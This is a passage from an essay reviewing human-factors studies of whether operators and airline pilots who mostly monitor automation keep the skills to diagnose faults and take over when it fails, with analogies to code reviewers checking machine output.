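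People may also stop checking the automated system. Gawron reports a 1996 experiment, described by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine task. They caught fewer than 40% of engine malfunctions, compared with 70% when they did the engine task themselves. In another experiment, the more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures people detected. People in the first experiment already had two other tasks, so Rouse's account suggests that a third manual task should have overloaded them. It seems more likely that they neglected the task they thought the machine was handling.

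But automation does not always make people worse at spotting errors. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987), in *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, gave nine people a computer decision task with the same errors in manual and automatic modes. People were better at telling errors from correct performance in the automatic mode, and more reluctant to report errors in the manual mode. Reviewing a machine's decisions may be closer to this decision task than to steering a cursor, so a code reviewer could well be a better judge of errors than the person or machine that wrote the code. That would support using people as checkers, but it would not show whether they could do the work themselves.

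Van den Eijkel and colleagues revisited the dispute by testing twenty airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot faced two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, an engine slowly lost power. In the other, ice built up and made the elevator, which controls pitch, less effective. The pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds in either mode. They noticed the ice after an average of 70 seconds by hand and 78 on autopilot, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

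With the autopilot on, eight of the twenty pilots noticed the icing problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. The control column moved as the autopilot compensated for the ice, and pilots who kept their hands on it noticed the problem about 23 seconds sooner on average than those who didn't. Some pilots flying by hand checked their suspicions by releasing pressure on the column and watching how the aircraft responded. A pilot monitoring the autopilot would have had to take over to do this. But flying by hand could also hide the problem, as the two pilots who noticed it late seem to have been correcting for the ice without realising it.

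Pilots who noticed a problem did not always diagnose it correctly either. All the pilots identified the engine failure, but only six suggested that ice had caused the other problem. Many blamed a jammed elevator, a fault in the trim system or a shift in the load.

All of these pilots could already fly, so the experiment compares ways of working and shows little about how people learned. Van den Eijkel and colleagues cite Kessel and Wickens's 1982 article for its comparison of controllers with monitors, not for its result on transfer. To repeat the transfer test and also measure recovery, researchers would need to train new volunteers only to monitor, then test them as they took over.

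### From monitoring to diagnosis

Idaszak and Hulin (1989), in *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, had monitors diagnose a failure, but the experiment varied how they monitored rather than whether they had controlled the system. The researchers had 112 male students monitor a simulated process in pairs while a film played nearby. They told some students to learn how the components affected one another and to make adjustments before any alarm went off. They told the others that the computer would signal when something needed adjusting, so they didn't need to watch the screen constantly.

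The active monitors noticed components reaching their limits after 6.7 seconds, compared with 8.8 for the passive monitors, and responded to alarms in 3.1 seconds instead of 4.8. The passive monitors remembered about twice as much of the film. But when the students drew the system from memory, the active monitors remembered on average only one more component value, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

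Then some components stopped responding to adjustments, and the students had to trace the fault through a diagram of the network, but not repair it. According to the abstract, active participation improved diagnosis, but the evidence for this is weak. Active monitors who discussed the problem with their partners gave the most plausible answers, and passive monitors who discussed it gave the least plausible ones, but this pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Paying closer attention for half an hour clearly made people better monitors, and may have made them slightly better at diagnosis.

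Kerstholt and Passenier came closer to testing a return to manual control in 2000, in an experiment that Gawron describes. Thirty maritime students dealt with disturbances in a simulated ship's systems with help from a computer. For some students, the computer made the diagnosis by itself, while others first had to enter values from the affected systems. Both groups got the same advice, but students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When Kerstholt and Passenier removed the help, the students who had been entering values approached problems in a more structured way, though Gawron doesn't report whether they solved more of them. Entering values that a computer could have read for itself seems to have given them practice at deciding where to look, which they could still use without its help.

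## Does practice at recognising plant faults teach people to correct them?

In *Fault management in supervisory control*, Kerstholt and Passenier report that maritime students kept their more structured habits after losing the computer's help, but that those who had entered readings themselves performed no differently from the rest. With thirty students in two groups, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit. Knowing where to look may also be only a small part of dealing with a fault, and the rest may need separate practice.

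### What an operator does during a fault

In *Process*, Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990) describe a simulated distillation plant they built to study how operators learn to manage faults. The plant concentrates a mixture from about 40% alcohol to about 85%, and six automatic controllers keep its flows, levels and temperature steady. When a controller's reading goes out of bounds, an alarm sounds. The operator opens a display of that controller's last fifteen minutes, works out the cause, selects it from a list and sends an imaginary repair crew. Until the crew finishes, the operator has to keep the plant steady by hand, if the fault allows it.

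A trainee who can tell plant faults apart knows what needs doing, but still has to carry it out. Suppose the flow through a valve is too low. If the controller has broken down, the valve stays where it was, but the operator can switch to manual and move it. If the valve has stuck, nobody can move it until it is repaired, and the operator can only work around it. If the controller is badly set, its corrections make the flow swing more and more widely, and the operator has to take over.

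Correcting a fault therefore means ordering the right repair and stabilising the plant in the meantime. Once the operator has the right diagnosis, the choice of repair follows almost automatically. Stabilising the plant is a different kind of work, and the operator may have to start it before knowing the cause.

Faults can also spread and make several readings go wrong together. In another experiment, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 39 maritime students several disturbances at once, some of them false alarms. The false alarms made the students slower to solve problems, and the students tended to deal with disturbances one at a time when they should have considered them together. A reviewer who approves or rejects items one by one doesn't practise considering several faults together either.

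Real operators can also shut the plant down, which is usually what instructions for unforeseen situations amount to, according to Goodstein (1986) in *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, the final report of a Nordic research project. But operators take pride in keeping a plant running, and shutting down means stopping production before they know what is wrong. That may be part of the reason the operators at Milford Haven kept their unit going for too long. Students running a simulated plant have no production to lose.

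Operators get little practice at any of this, because automation handles normal running and serious faults are rare. Goodstein adds that operators keep learning from everyday work, so they can forget the rules for rare events or confuse them with the rules they use all the time. If so, years of smooth operation could make operators somewhat worse at handling rare events.

### Eight faults on a screen

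People can quickly learn to recognise faults. In *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975), Duncan and Shepherd projected life-size slides of a mocked-up control panel, each showing the readings that a particular fault would produce, and asked 17 trainees to name the fault. The trainees saw 89 panels on average in half an hour, far more failures than they would see in a working plant. A day later they took a test of 32 slides, in which each of eight faults appeared four times. They made four errors in 544 diagnoses, and no trainee made more than one.

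The trainees had to name the fault themselves, which is more than a checker does when judging a machine's diagnosis. But they didn't have to choose a remedy, and because the panel was shown on slides, they couldn't see how it would respond to one.

Duncan and Shepherd concluded that trainees relied on the fewest cues that would separate the faults, and changed their cues as the set of faults grew. They considered this a strength, because a diagnosis based on few cues should hold up better under stress. But it is a weakness when the fault is unfamiliar. Three lamps that are each on or off can show eight patterns, so in the extreme case a trainee could identify all eight faults from three lamps. A ninth fault would have to produce one of the same eight patterns, and the trainee would mistake it for a familiar fault without hesitation.

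Some of the trainees instead checked the instruments one by one, using rules of thumb about how the plant functions, and would presumably have been harder to fool. In *Training Process Control Skills*, a later paper for chemical engineers, Shepherd says that trainees who analyse the problem can transfer their skill to non-routine situations, while those who recognise patterns cannot. Both kinds of trainee may get full marks on familiar faults, so he advises instructors to watch how trainees reach their answers.

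Shepherd defines a skilled operator as someone who knows which information to monitor, can choose an action that brings about the necessary change, and watches the result to decide whether to adjust the action or stop. The slides gave practice only in knowing which information to monitor. Bainbridge had the same objection to teaching people only to recognise faults.

### Rules, theory and unfamiliar faults

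Researchers have disagreed about what to teach people so that they can diagnose faults they have never seen before. Shepherd and several colleagues compared three training methods in 1977. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) lists this among the studies in which people taught procedures did at least as well as people taught the principles of the system, on both familiar and unfamiliar faults. But in 1988 Patrick and Haines found that trainees taught diagnostic rules of thumb did as well as the others on familiar faults, but worse on new ones than trainees who had heard a "technical story" about what the components do.

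These results need not conflict, because they may depend largely on which rules the trainers chose. Unlike a rule tied to a particular set of alarms, a rule such as "compare what goes into a vessel with what comes out" works for faults that nobody has listed, and it would have helped at Milford Haven.

In the Nordic project, operators who took a course in diagnostic rules were very satisfied with it, and their instructors wanted such training included in the basic course. This is evidence that the rules made sense to people who run real plants, but not that the operators diagnosed faults any better afterwards.

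Sauer and colleagues compared two kinds of training on CAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and the operator has to take over by hand when one of them fails. The subsystems affect one another, so a clumsy correction can cause a second disturbance. Twenty-five people trained extensively, some with exact procedures for each fault and others with an explanation of how the parts interact. Sauer and colleagues expected the procedures to help more with practised faults and the explanation to help more with new faults and emergencies. The type of training affected how people managed the system and how they pictured it, but made little difference to how well they controlled it. The maritime students had also changed their approach to faults without getting better at correcting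 them.

Seventeen of the 25 came back after eight months without practice. Sauer and colleagues had expected a general decline but found none, although people concentrated more on the main task when faults were complex. This is mildly reassuring about Bainbridge's fear that manual skill fades without use. Earlier research suggests that people forget very little of a skill that involves continuous control, and more of one that consists of separate steps. But all of these people had learned by doing the work, so their good memory doesn't offer the same reassurance about a trainee who never did it.

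Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (2010), used the same simulation to compare three five-hour courses, all covering the same five faults:

- The first drilled students in the faults step by step.
- The second had them shift their attention between stabilising the system and diagnosing the fault.
- The third also stopped the simulation at random moments and asked students about its current state and what would happen next.

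Forty students completed tests straight after training and again two and six weeks later. Those who had done the drills were best at diagnosing the faults they had practised. The course with the interruptions helped students diagnose new faults. Neither advantage extended to controlling the system, where practice at shifting attention was less effective than Burkolter and colleagues had expected.

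The result gives some support to prediction as a way of learning to diagnose faults, and asking a code reviewer to predict the effect of a change before its release would be a similar exercise. But these students also handled faults themselves during the course, so the experiment doesn't show how much prediction would achieve without that practice.

### When researchers took the aid away

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether people who check a machine's diagnoses can still cope without it. They trained 56 engineering students on a revised version of the life-support simulation. On the first day, everyone learned to identify and manage all the possible faults by hand, and on the second, they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the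 middle three, 14 students continued by hand, while the other 42 each had one of three aids.

| What the aid did | What was left to the student | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | Checking the diagnosis, choosing the actions, carrying them out | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed the actions | Checking the diagnosis, carrying out the actions | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
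| Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once approved | Checking and approving | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

For two hours, the students with the third aid did little except check its output. While the aid was working, they identified faults fastest and kept the oxygen closest to its target, so a manager looking only at those two hours would have had good reason to choose it.

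In the last block, the students worked without the aids. They diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start, with no sign of lower accuracy. Manzey and colleagues concluded that students with aids had kept learning about the system, with benefits comparable to those of working by hand throughout. This is encouraging for people who check automated work, though these students probably kept learning because of the way they checked. Manzey and colleagues had warned them that the aid could be wrong. Before accepting a diagnosis, the students carried out on average 93.5% of the checks needed to confirm it, mostly by opening the gauges they would have used to find the fault themselves. A reviewer who glances at an output and approves it wouldn't get the same practice.

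The results were different for stabilising the system, which the students had to do by controlling the affected part by hand during the minute each repair took. Those whose aids had left the actions to them kept the oxygen within limits better in the last block than in the first, while those whose aid had acted for them got slightly worse. This fits Anderson's theory, since people kept improving at what they had continued to practise.

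The evidence for it is fairly weak, though. The difference between the groups barely reached statistical significance (F = 4.46 against a threshold of about 4.1), in an analysis that pooled the students who had the first two aids. Manzey and colleagues report no direct test of whether control suffered more than diagnosis. Their measure of accuracy was also coarse, because one mistake in a block of six faults lowers a student's score by 17 percentage points.

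A smaller finding may matter more for checkers. In the hardest diagnoses, two faults gave the same gauge readings until somebody intervened and watched the response, much like the two imaginary plants that could not be told apart by watching alone. Most students with the third aid opened the gauges but tended to skip the interventions. They no longer had to operate the controls after approving a repair, and apparently they also stopped using them to diagnose faults.

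Late in the session, each aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Eighteen of the 42 students using an aid accepted it, whereas only one of the 14 working by hand got the same fault wrong. Eleven of the eighteen had opened every gauge they needed to see the mistake. Unlike the students who missed the mistake, those who caught it had slowed down over the readings that didn't fit. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues found signs that people can make such errors by skipping checks, dismissing contradictory readings, or looking at the readings without taking them in.

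All of these students had learned to diagnose such faults by hand, and the manual group's results suggest that most of them could have diagnosed this one. Many failed when an answer was already on the screen. Being able to diagnose a fault evidently does not guarantee being able to check somebody else's diagnosis, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring either skill from the other.

Earlier experiments give mixed results on how much an aid should do. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 planning task in which Endsley and Kiris found that people took longer to make decisions after losing their aid. The slowdown was greatest among those whose aid most resembled the one that acted once a person approved. People's thinking suffered in that task, although it seemed unimpaired in the life-support simulation.

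In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues used essentially the same simulation to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. When the automation failed completely, people used to the second aid coped better. They had also spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses, perhaps because the veto period gave them a fixed time to do so. What people do while the aid is working may matter more than how much of the work it takes over. But the result is hard to interpret, because time pressure differed between the two aids and practice effects were strong. Manzey and colleagues describe the result inconsistently, first as favouring the more automated aid and later as agreeing with their own finding.

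Manzey's students spent the first day learning to do everything by hand and worked by hand again in the first block of the second day, so they were closer to Bainbridge's former manual operators than to new recruits trained only to verify. If two hours of approving repairs was enough to hold back their control of the system, somebody who had never stabilised it would presumably do worse. But two hours of this work in a two-day experiment is too little to show either a slow decline or a slow accumulation of useful experience.

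The simulation also made the operators' task easier, because it had only nine possible faults and a menu that included the right repair for each. The Amazon engineers had no such menu during the second failure.

The original designers of CAMS greatly sped up its physical processes to fit them into a test session, so a student soon sees whether a correction is working. Shepherd writes that in an industrial process this confirmation may take several hours. An operator who waits for it may act too late, so operators have to judge the size of a correction in advance, and approving repairs gives them little practice at that.

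## What does airline flying show about pilots who mostly monitor?

Manzey's students approved repairs for two hours, whereas airline pilots may supervise an autopilot for thirty years. Airlines also regularly test pilots in simulators where an instructor can turn off the automation. Pilots who have done little hand flying lately tend to fly less precisely than those who have done more, and some struggle with the navigation and troubleshooting that computers normally handle. But all of these pilots learned to fly by hand before they began to monitor. There is much less evidence about pilots who have done little except monitor.

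### Who is flying the aircraft?

An airliner has two pilots at the controls. The *pilot flying* is responsible for the aircraft's path, while the *pilot monitoring* handles the radio, calls out the checklists, and checks both the automation and the other pilot. The autopilot does most of the steering, so even the pilot flying spends most of the time monitoring it. Airline pilots typically fly by hand only for the first and last few minutes of a flight, according to *Pilot Handling Skills*, an aviation reference article. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, a figure cited in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

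Even in those few minutes, pilots often follow a computer's guidance. A *flight director* calculates the control movements needed to stay on course and displays them for the pilot to follow. Flying on *raw data* means flying without it, so the pilot has to read the instruments and decide on each correction. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 Boeing 747 pilots about their habits. To keep their skills sharp, eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but left the flight director on. Only two said they at least sometimes switched off both.

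Pilots get plenty of experience monitoring but little training in it. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 19 simulator training plans and found that only five specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they didn't know how to assess it except by listening for the remarks pilots make aloud when something changes. So a pilot who takes over badly after years of monitoring may never have learned to monitor well, and pilots with better training in monitoring might take over more successfully.

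### Recent practice and precise flying

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline just after their annual licence check. They averaged about 5,900 hours of commercial flying, but in the previous month they had disconnected the autopilot early on an average of only three approaches, and some had not done so at all. In the simulator, each pilot flew an approach on one engine, in cloud and a crosswind, without the autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. The runway never came into view, so they had to abandon the landing and climb away.

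An examiner rated 22% of the pilots as merely tolerable, meaning they were not necessarily endangering the aircraft but should not serve as an example to others. Total flying hours did not predict how well a pilot did. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed variation. Career hours on older, less automated aircraft were not reliably related to how closely pilots held their path or speed, though pilots with more of those hours made smaller control movements in parts of the test.

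Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long-term experience, but his evidence for this is weaker than it looks. He seems to have compared each with the same 74 measures of performance, and he found twelve significant correlations for recent practice and six for long-term experience. But the reported probabilities imply that he used a one-tailed test for recent practice, which counts weaker correlations as significant, and a two-tailed test for long-term experience. Under the two-tailed test, only five of the twelve correlations would remain significant, and chance alone would produce three or four among 74 measures. The airspeed result is the strongest of the five.

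Pilots also partly decide how often they fly by hand. Some told Ebbatson that they faced a "catch 22" in which disconnecting the autopilot increased their workload and the risk of straying outside the airline's limits, but leaving it on let their skills fade. Good hand fliers may be more willing to take that risk, so their skill may be partly a cause of their practice as well as a result of it.

Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly avoided this problem by comparing short-haul with long-haul pilots. A long-haul pilot gets few landings, however keen he or she may be. The airline selected the 126 pilots at random, so the sample wasn't limited to confident volunteers. A follow-up paper by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), *Stirring the Pot*, gives the averages for each group:

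| Group | Pilots | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in a gusty wind with the cloud base at 270 feet. The pilots then had to use raw data to follow the radio beams that mark the approach path. Short-haul pilots stayed closer to the path than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision significantly better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. The short-haul captains had left flight school about six years before the long-haul first officers, so time since training can't easily explain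 why the captains flew more precisely.

The type of aircraft might explain the difference between the short-haul and long-haul pilots. Short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320, and long-haul pilots flew a simulated A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and they assume that pilots can control both with similar precision. They acknowledge, however, that the experiment can't separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of practice. A cleaner comparison would put two groups in the A340, one that flies only long-haul and one that flies both types of aircraft.

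The difference in manual flying is large enough to matter in practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues from the same research programme, compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the limits required for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers. That difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.07), but the captains' typical deviations from the path were more than twice as large, which was very unlikely to be chance. The captains were also about twenty years older, and their last two simulator sessions had covered command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

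The pilots' use of the controls fits Bainbridge's description of operators who have lost manual skill and keep correcting. In an early analysis of the Airbus data, long-haul captains moved the stick more than short-haul first officers and more often moved it in two directions at once. Pilots who mostly made one correction at a time stayed closer to the path. Ebbatson also found that pilots with more recent practice moved the controls less.

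Pilots may not realise how much skill they have lost. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 American airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their average score on every manoeuvre was below the standard for an airline licence. On a five-point scale where 4 was the standard, the averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns. Nobody had briefed the pilots on the manoeuvres, so the test was closer to a real failure than an ordinary check flight is. But the researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost.

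### Steering the aircraft and keeping track of it

Pilots may retain hand control better than other flying skills. Casner and colleagues tested their 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator with different kinds of automation turned off. When they flew an approach on raw instrument data, one pilot went fully off course to the side and two went fully off the vertical path. As a group, the pilots missed three of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. They had more trouble when they had to abandon the approach and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand control as a little rusty but largely intact.

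The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged where they had to abandon the approach by at least two nautical miles. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio navigation equipment correctly, so they evidently remembered how to use it, but they lost track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

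Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
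| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Like the students in the laboratory, the pilots were better at noticing a failure than at responding to it. They noticed the problem in 47 of 48 cases, but often failed to do what should have followed. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times. Pilots whose airlines at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar faults.

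Practice alone doesn't easily explain why hand control held up better. None of the pilots practised the old style of navigation, but few practised raw-data flying either, and they still did it fairly well. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand control but forgot many of the procedures. In the retention research that Sauer and colleagues cite, people likewise retained continuous control better than tasks made up of separate steps.

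Still, Casner and colleagues used different tasks and error thresholds to measure steering and navigation. They had no scores from the years when the pilots navigated this way every day, and no comparison group that still did, so some of the errors may date from the pilots' training. Hand control also looks less well preserved in Ebbatson's study, probably because he measured small differences in precision on a harder task, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation.

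Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were on something other than the flight 20% of the time when the automation flew, compared with 7% when they flew on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates may preserve the skill, whereas those who leave it to the computer lose it.

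If so, attentive checking could help people keep the thinking skills they need to step in. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation may also arise because some people concentrate better than others, whether they are watching a computer or doing the task themselves.

### What these pilots had already learned

Casner and colleagues limit their conclusions to pilots who mastered the basic skills at the start, and warn that a change in training, particularly less emphasis on hand flying, might invalidate their findings. Everyone in these studies had flown by hand, and even the long-haul pilots still landed an aircraft two or three times a month.

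Ebbatson compared pilots who had spent many years on less automated aircraft with pilots who had spent few. All of them held professional licences and had passed a check that included basic manual handling. Extra experience from long ago may add little once people have that foundation. His results don't show that early experience of hand flying is unimportant, because he didn't test people without the foundation.

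The studies give some evidence that watching the autopilot fly maintains manual skill less well than flying by hand. Ebbatson's pilots averaged 25 flights a month, so even those who rarely flew an approach by hand had seen many approaches on autopilot. Even so, pilots who had flown more recent approaches by hand held their speed more steadily. The long-haul results are harder to interpret because those pilots spend most of their time in cruise and see few approaches of any kind. They may have lacked practice at watching approaches as well as flying them.

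Monitoring appears to help pilots pay attention to their instruments, at least while they are doing it. In the 2025 simulator experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed the failing engine from its pressure gauge when the autopilot was flying, compared with seven when they flew by hand. The rest mostly noticed a change in speed when the autopilot was flying, or the aircraft's movement when they flew by hand. The moving control column alerted most of the 20 pilots to icing, but pilots monitoring an autopilot may soon lose that cue because newer aircraft increasingly have controls that stay still while the autopilot flies.

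### Pilots closer to monitoring-only training

Relief pilots look like a promising natural experiment. On long flights, they take over during the cruise so that the main crew can rest, and some do little else for years before promotion to a job that includes take-offs and landings. Australia treats the role as a separate qualification with its own flight test, which is recorded on CASA's form *Type rating* (2023). In *Cruise Relief Pilots*, IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, recommends that relief pilots' regular training counter the decay of skills they don't use at work, including manual handling and workload management, and cover the whole flight, not just the cruise.

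These recommendations reflect pilots' concerns and don't measure how relief pilots perform. There seems to be no published comparison between promoted relief pilots and colleagues who had been landing aircraft all along. Such a comparison would also have to account for selection and retraining, because airlines choose whom to promote and retrain them first. If weaker relief pilots drop out or stay in the cruise role, studying only those who are promoted will make the job look like better preparation than it is. The most useful measurement would come from the first simulator session of a relief pilot's promotion course, before retraining could restore lost skills. But relief pilots had to fly by hand to get their licences, so the comparison would measure the loss of skills they once had (deskilling) rather than the failure to acquire them (never-skilling).

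Airline cadets start with far less flying experience than pilots who built up their hours elsewhere, for example in the military or at smaller airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization introduced the multi-crew pilot licence, which trains people for a two-pilot airline cockpit from the start, with more time in simulators and less in real aircraft. Critics argued that pilots with so few hours would be less competent. *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013) examined the broader question of experience by comparing the two groups at three airlines, using results from routine flights and from simulator checks that included emergencies.

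Every pilot met the required standard, and the groups differed only in how many exceeded it. Experienced pilots did better on normal landings at two of the three airlines, but the groups did not differ consistently on the other required manoeuvres. At all three airlines, experienced pilots also scored higher on leadership and situation awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing and what will happen next. At one airline, the difference was smaller among cadets who had been there for five years. Todd and Thomas concluded that cadet training was a valid route into an airline. They also noted that many flying hours do not guarantee good performance, citing the experienced crew lost on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

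This is good evidence that a shorter, well-designed course can produce competent airline pilots. It is weaker evidence about learning through monitoring, since the cadets had flown by hand in training and continued to do so at work. The study compared entry routes and flying hours, and did not single out holders of the multi-crew licence. Airlines also select cadets carefully, and the results exclude those who fail the course. When everyone passes a check flight, the results show little about how close anyone came to failing, and pilots know roughly what to expect. Still, the weakness in situation awareness fits with Casner's study, where veterans also found keeping track of the flight hardest.

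Drone pilots who steer with a stick have learned by controlling the aircraft, even if they have never flown a crewed one, so they aren't monitoring-only trainees. The useful comparison would involve pilots whose drones fly themselves, and who only set the route and watch. Researchers could compare how those with and without experience in crewed aircraft respond when the automation fails. They would have to allow for selection here too, since an air force may choose the two groups for different abilities, and former aircraft pilots are likely to be older. Drone pilots also can't feel the aircraft move, which could make former pilots' experience less useful than it would be in a cockpit.

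### Who keeps count of hand flying?

In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Three years later the Office of Inspector General found that the agency had no way to determine how often pilots did so and had not checked whether its advice had made a difference. The FAA also lacked a process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at manual flight. It had issued a new training rule in late 2013, but airlines did not have to comply until 2019.

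The FAA was asking pilots to practise flying by hand more, but they were getting fewer chances to do it. The agency had introduced more than 1,550 procedures in which aircraft follow precise satellite-guided routes, usually with the help of automation. Airlines also require pilots to use the autopilot at high altitude, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers an economic explanation for why organisations may let practice lapse. It models an organisation that pays for its staff to practise checking and bears the cost of the errors they miss. The better its automated checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice, even though it foresees that skills will fade.

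In the model's numerical example, an organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75%. The model derives these figures from its assumptions, and nobody has observed them in an airline. The model also concerns whether people can detect errors without help, and pilots in the simulator were better at that than at the recovery.

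Gan and Gan also review the studies of airline pilots and conclude that none isolates how a change in practice affects later skill. They propose linking records of people's work to repeated tests of their unaided performance. Airlines are well placed to do this because flight recorders can show when the autopilot was on and pilots return to the simulator every year. An airline could add up each new pilot's hand-flown minutes and see whether those with the fewest fell behind in the simulator tests.

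## Why are real failures harder than the errors met in routine checking?

A pilot in a scheduled simulator test knows that something is about to go wrong, and often knows roughly what, but real failures come without notice. A person may take over badly for at least three reasons, which can look much the same to an observer: they may lack the skill, they may have the skill but have lost track of what the system is doing, or the failure may be so unexpected that they misread it despite knowing the remedy.

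### When automation does something unexpected

In a 1997 handbook chapter, Sarter, Woods and Billings described *automation surprises*, events in which automation does something its users did not expect. De Boer and Dekker (2017) summarise the usual pattern in *Models of Automation Surprise*. The system acts without an immediate instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. The users find out only when they notice strange behaviour, which may already have had serious consequences.

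Modes are a common source of trouble. An autopilot follows different rules in different modes, and it can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. The only sign may be a few letters on a display. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) describes the crash of a China Airlines Airbus near Nagoya in April 1994. The autopilot was in go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing, while the pilots were still trying to land. They pushed the nose down, and the autopilot, as its mode required, adjusted the trim to bring it back up. The aircraft eventually pitched up to about 52 degrees, slowed to 78 knots and stalled.

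Most surprises are much less serious. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that each experienced about three a year. Fewer than 10% of these surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state. The typical pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Pilots with less flying experience reported more surprises.

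The survey is less informative about why surprises happen. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases, too much trust in the automation in 12%, and poor awareness of the situation in 8%. De Boer and Dekker take the reported malfunctions as signs that pilots did not understand the system, because aircraft systems rarely malfunction. They may be right, but nobody checked what had happened on those flights. Pilots also said they discovered 89% of the surprises themselves, but that figure leaves out any surprises that nobody noticed.

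Routine checking rarely puts people in this position. The junior engineer opens one proposed change at a time, and any error is in the text in front of her and will stay there while she rereads it or asks a colleague. She also expects errors, because finding them is her job. During an outage, the fault could be anywhere in a running service, and its effects may spread while she thinks. The automation may also keep acting, as Amazon's program did when it deleted the database's remaining addresses.

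### Slow faults and sudden ones

Beringer and Harris measured how long pilots took to respond when an autopilot failed. They told 29 private and professional pilots that the study was about the routine use of autopilots, then introduced four failures during a simulated flight of about 70 minutes. In one, the autopilot rolled the aircraft past the intended angle at six degrees a second. Half the pilots disconnected it within 8 seconds and 69% within 13, but the slowest took 107 seconds.

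American certification standards assumed that a pilot in cruise would act within three seconds of noticing such a roll. Beringer and Harris timed their pilots from the start of the failure, so their figures include the time to notice it and are not directly comparable. Even so, a designer who relied on the three-second assumption would have badly underestimated how long the slowest pilots took to respond.

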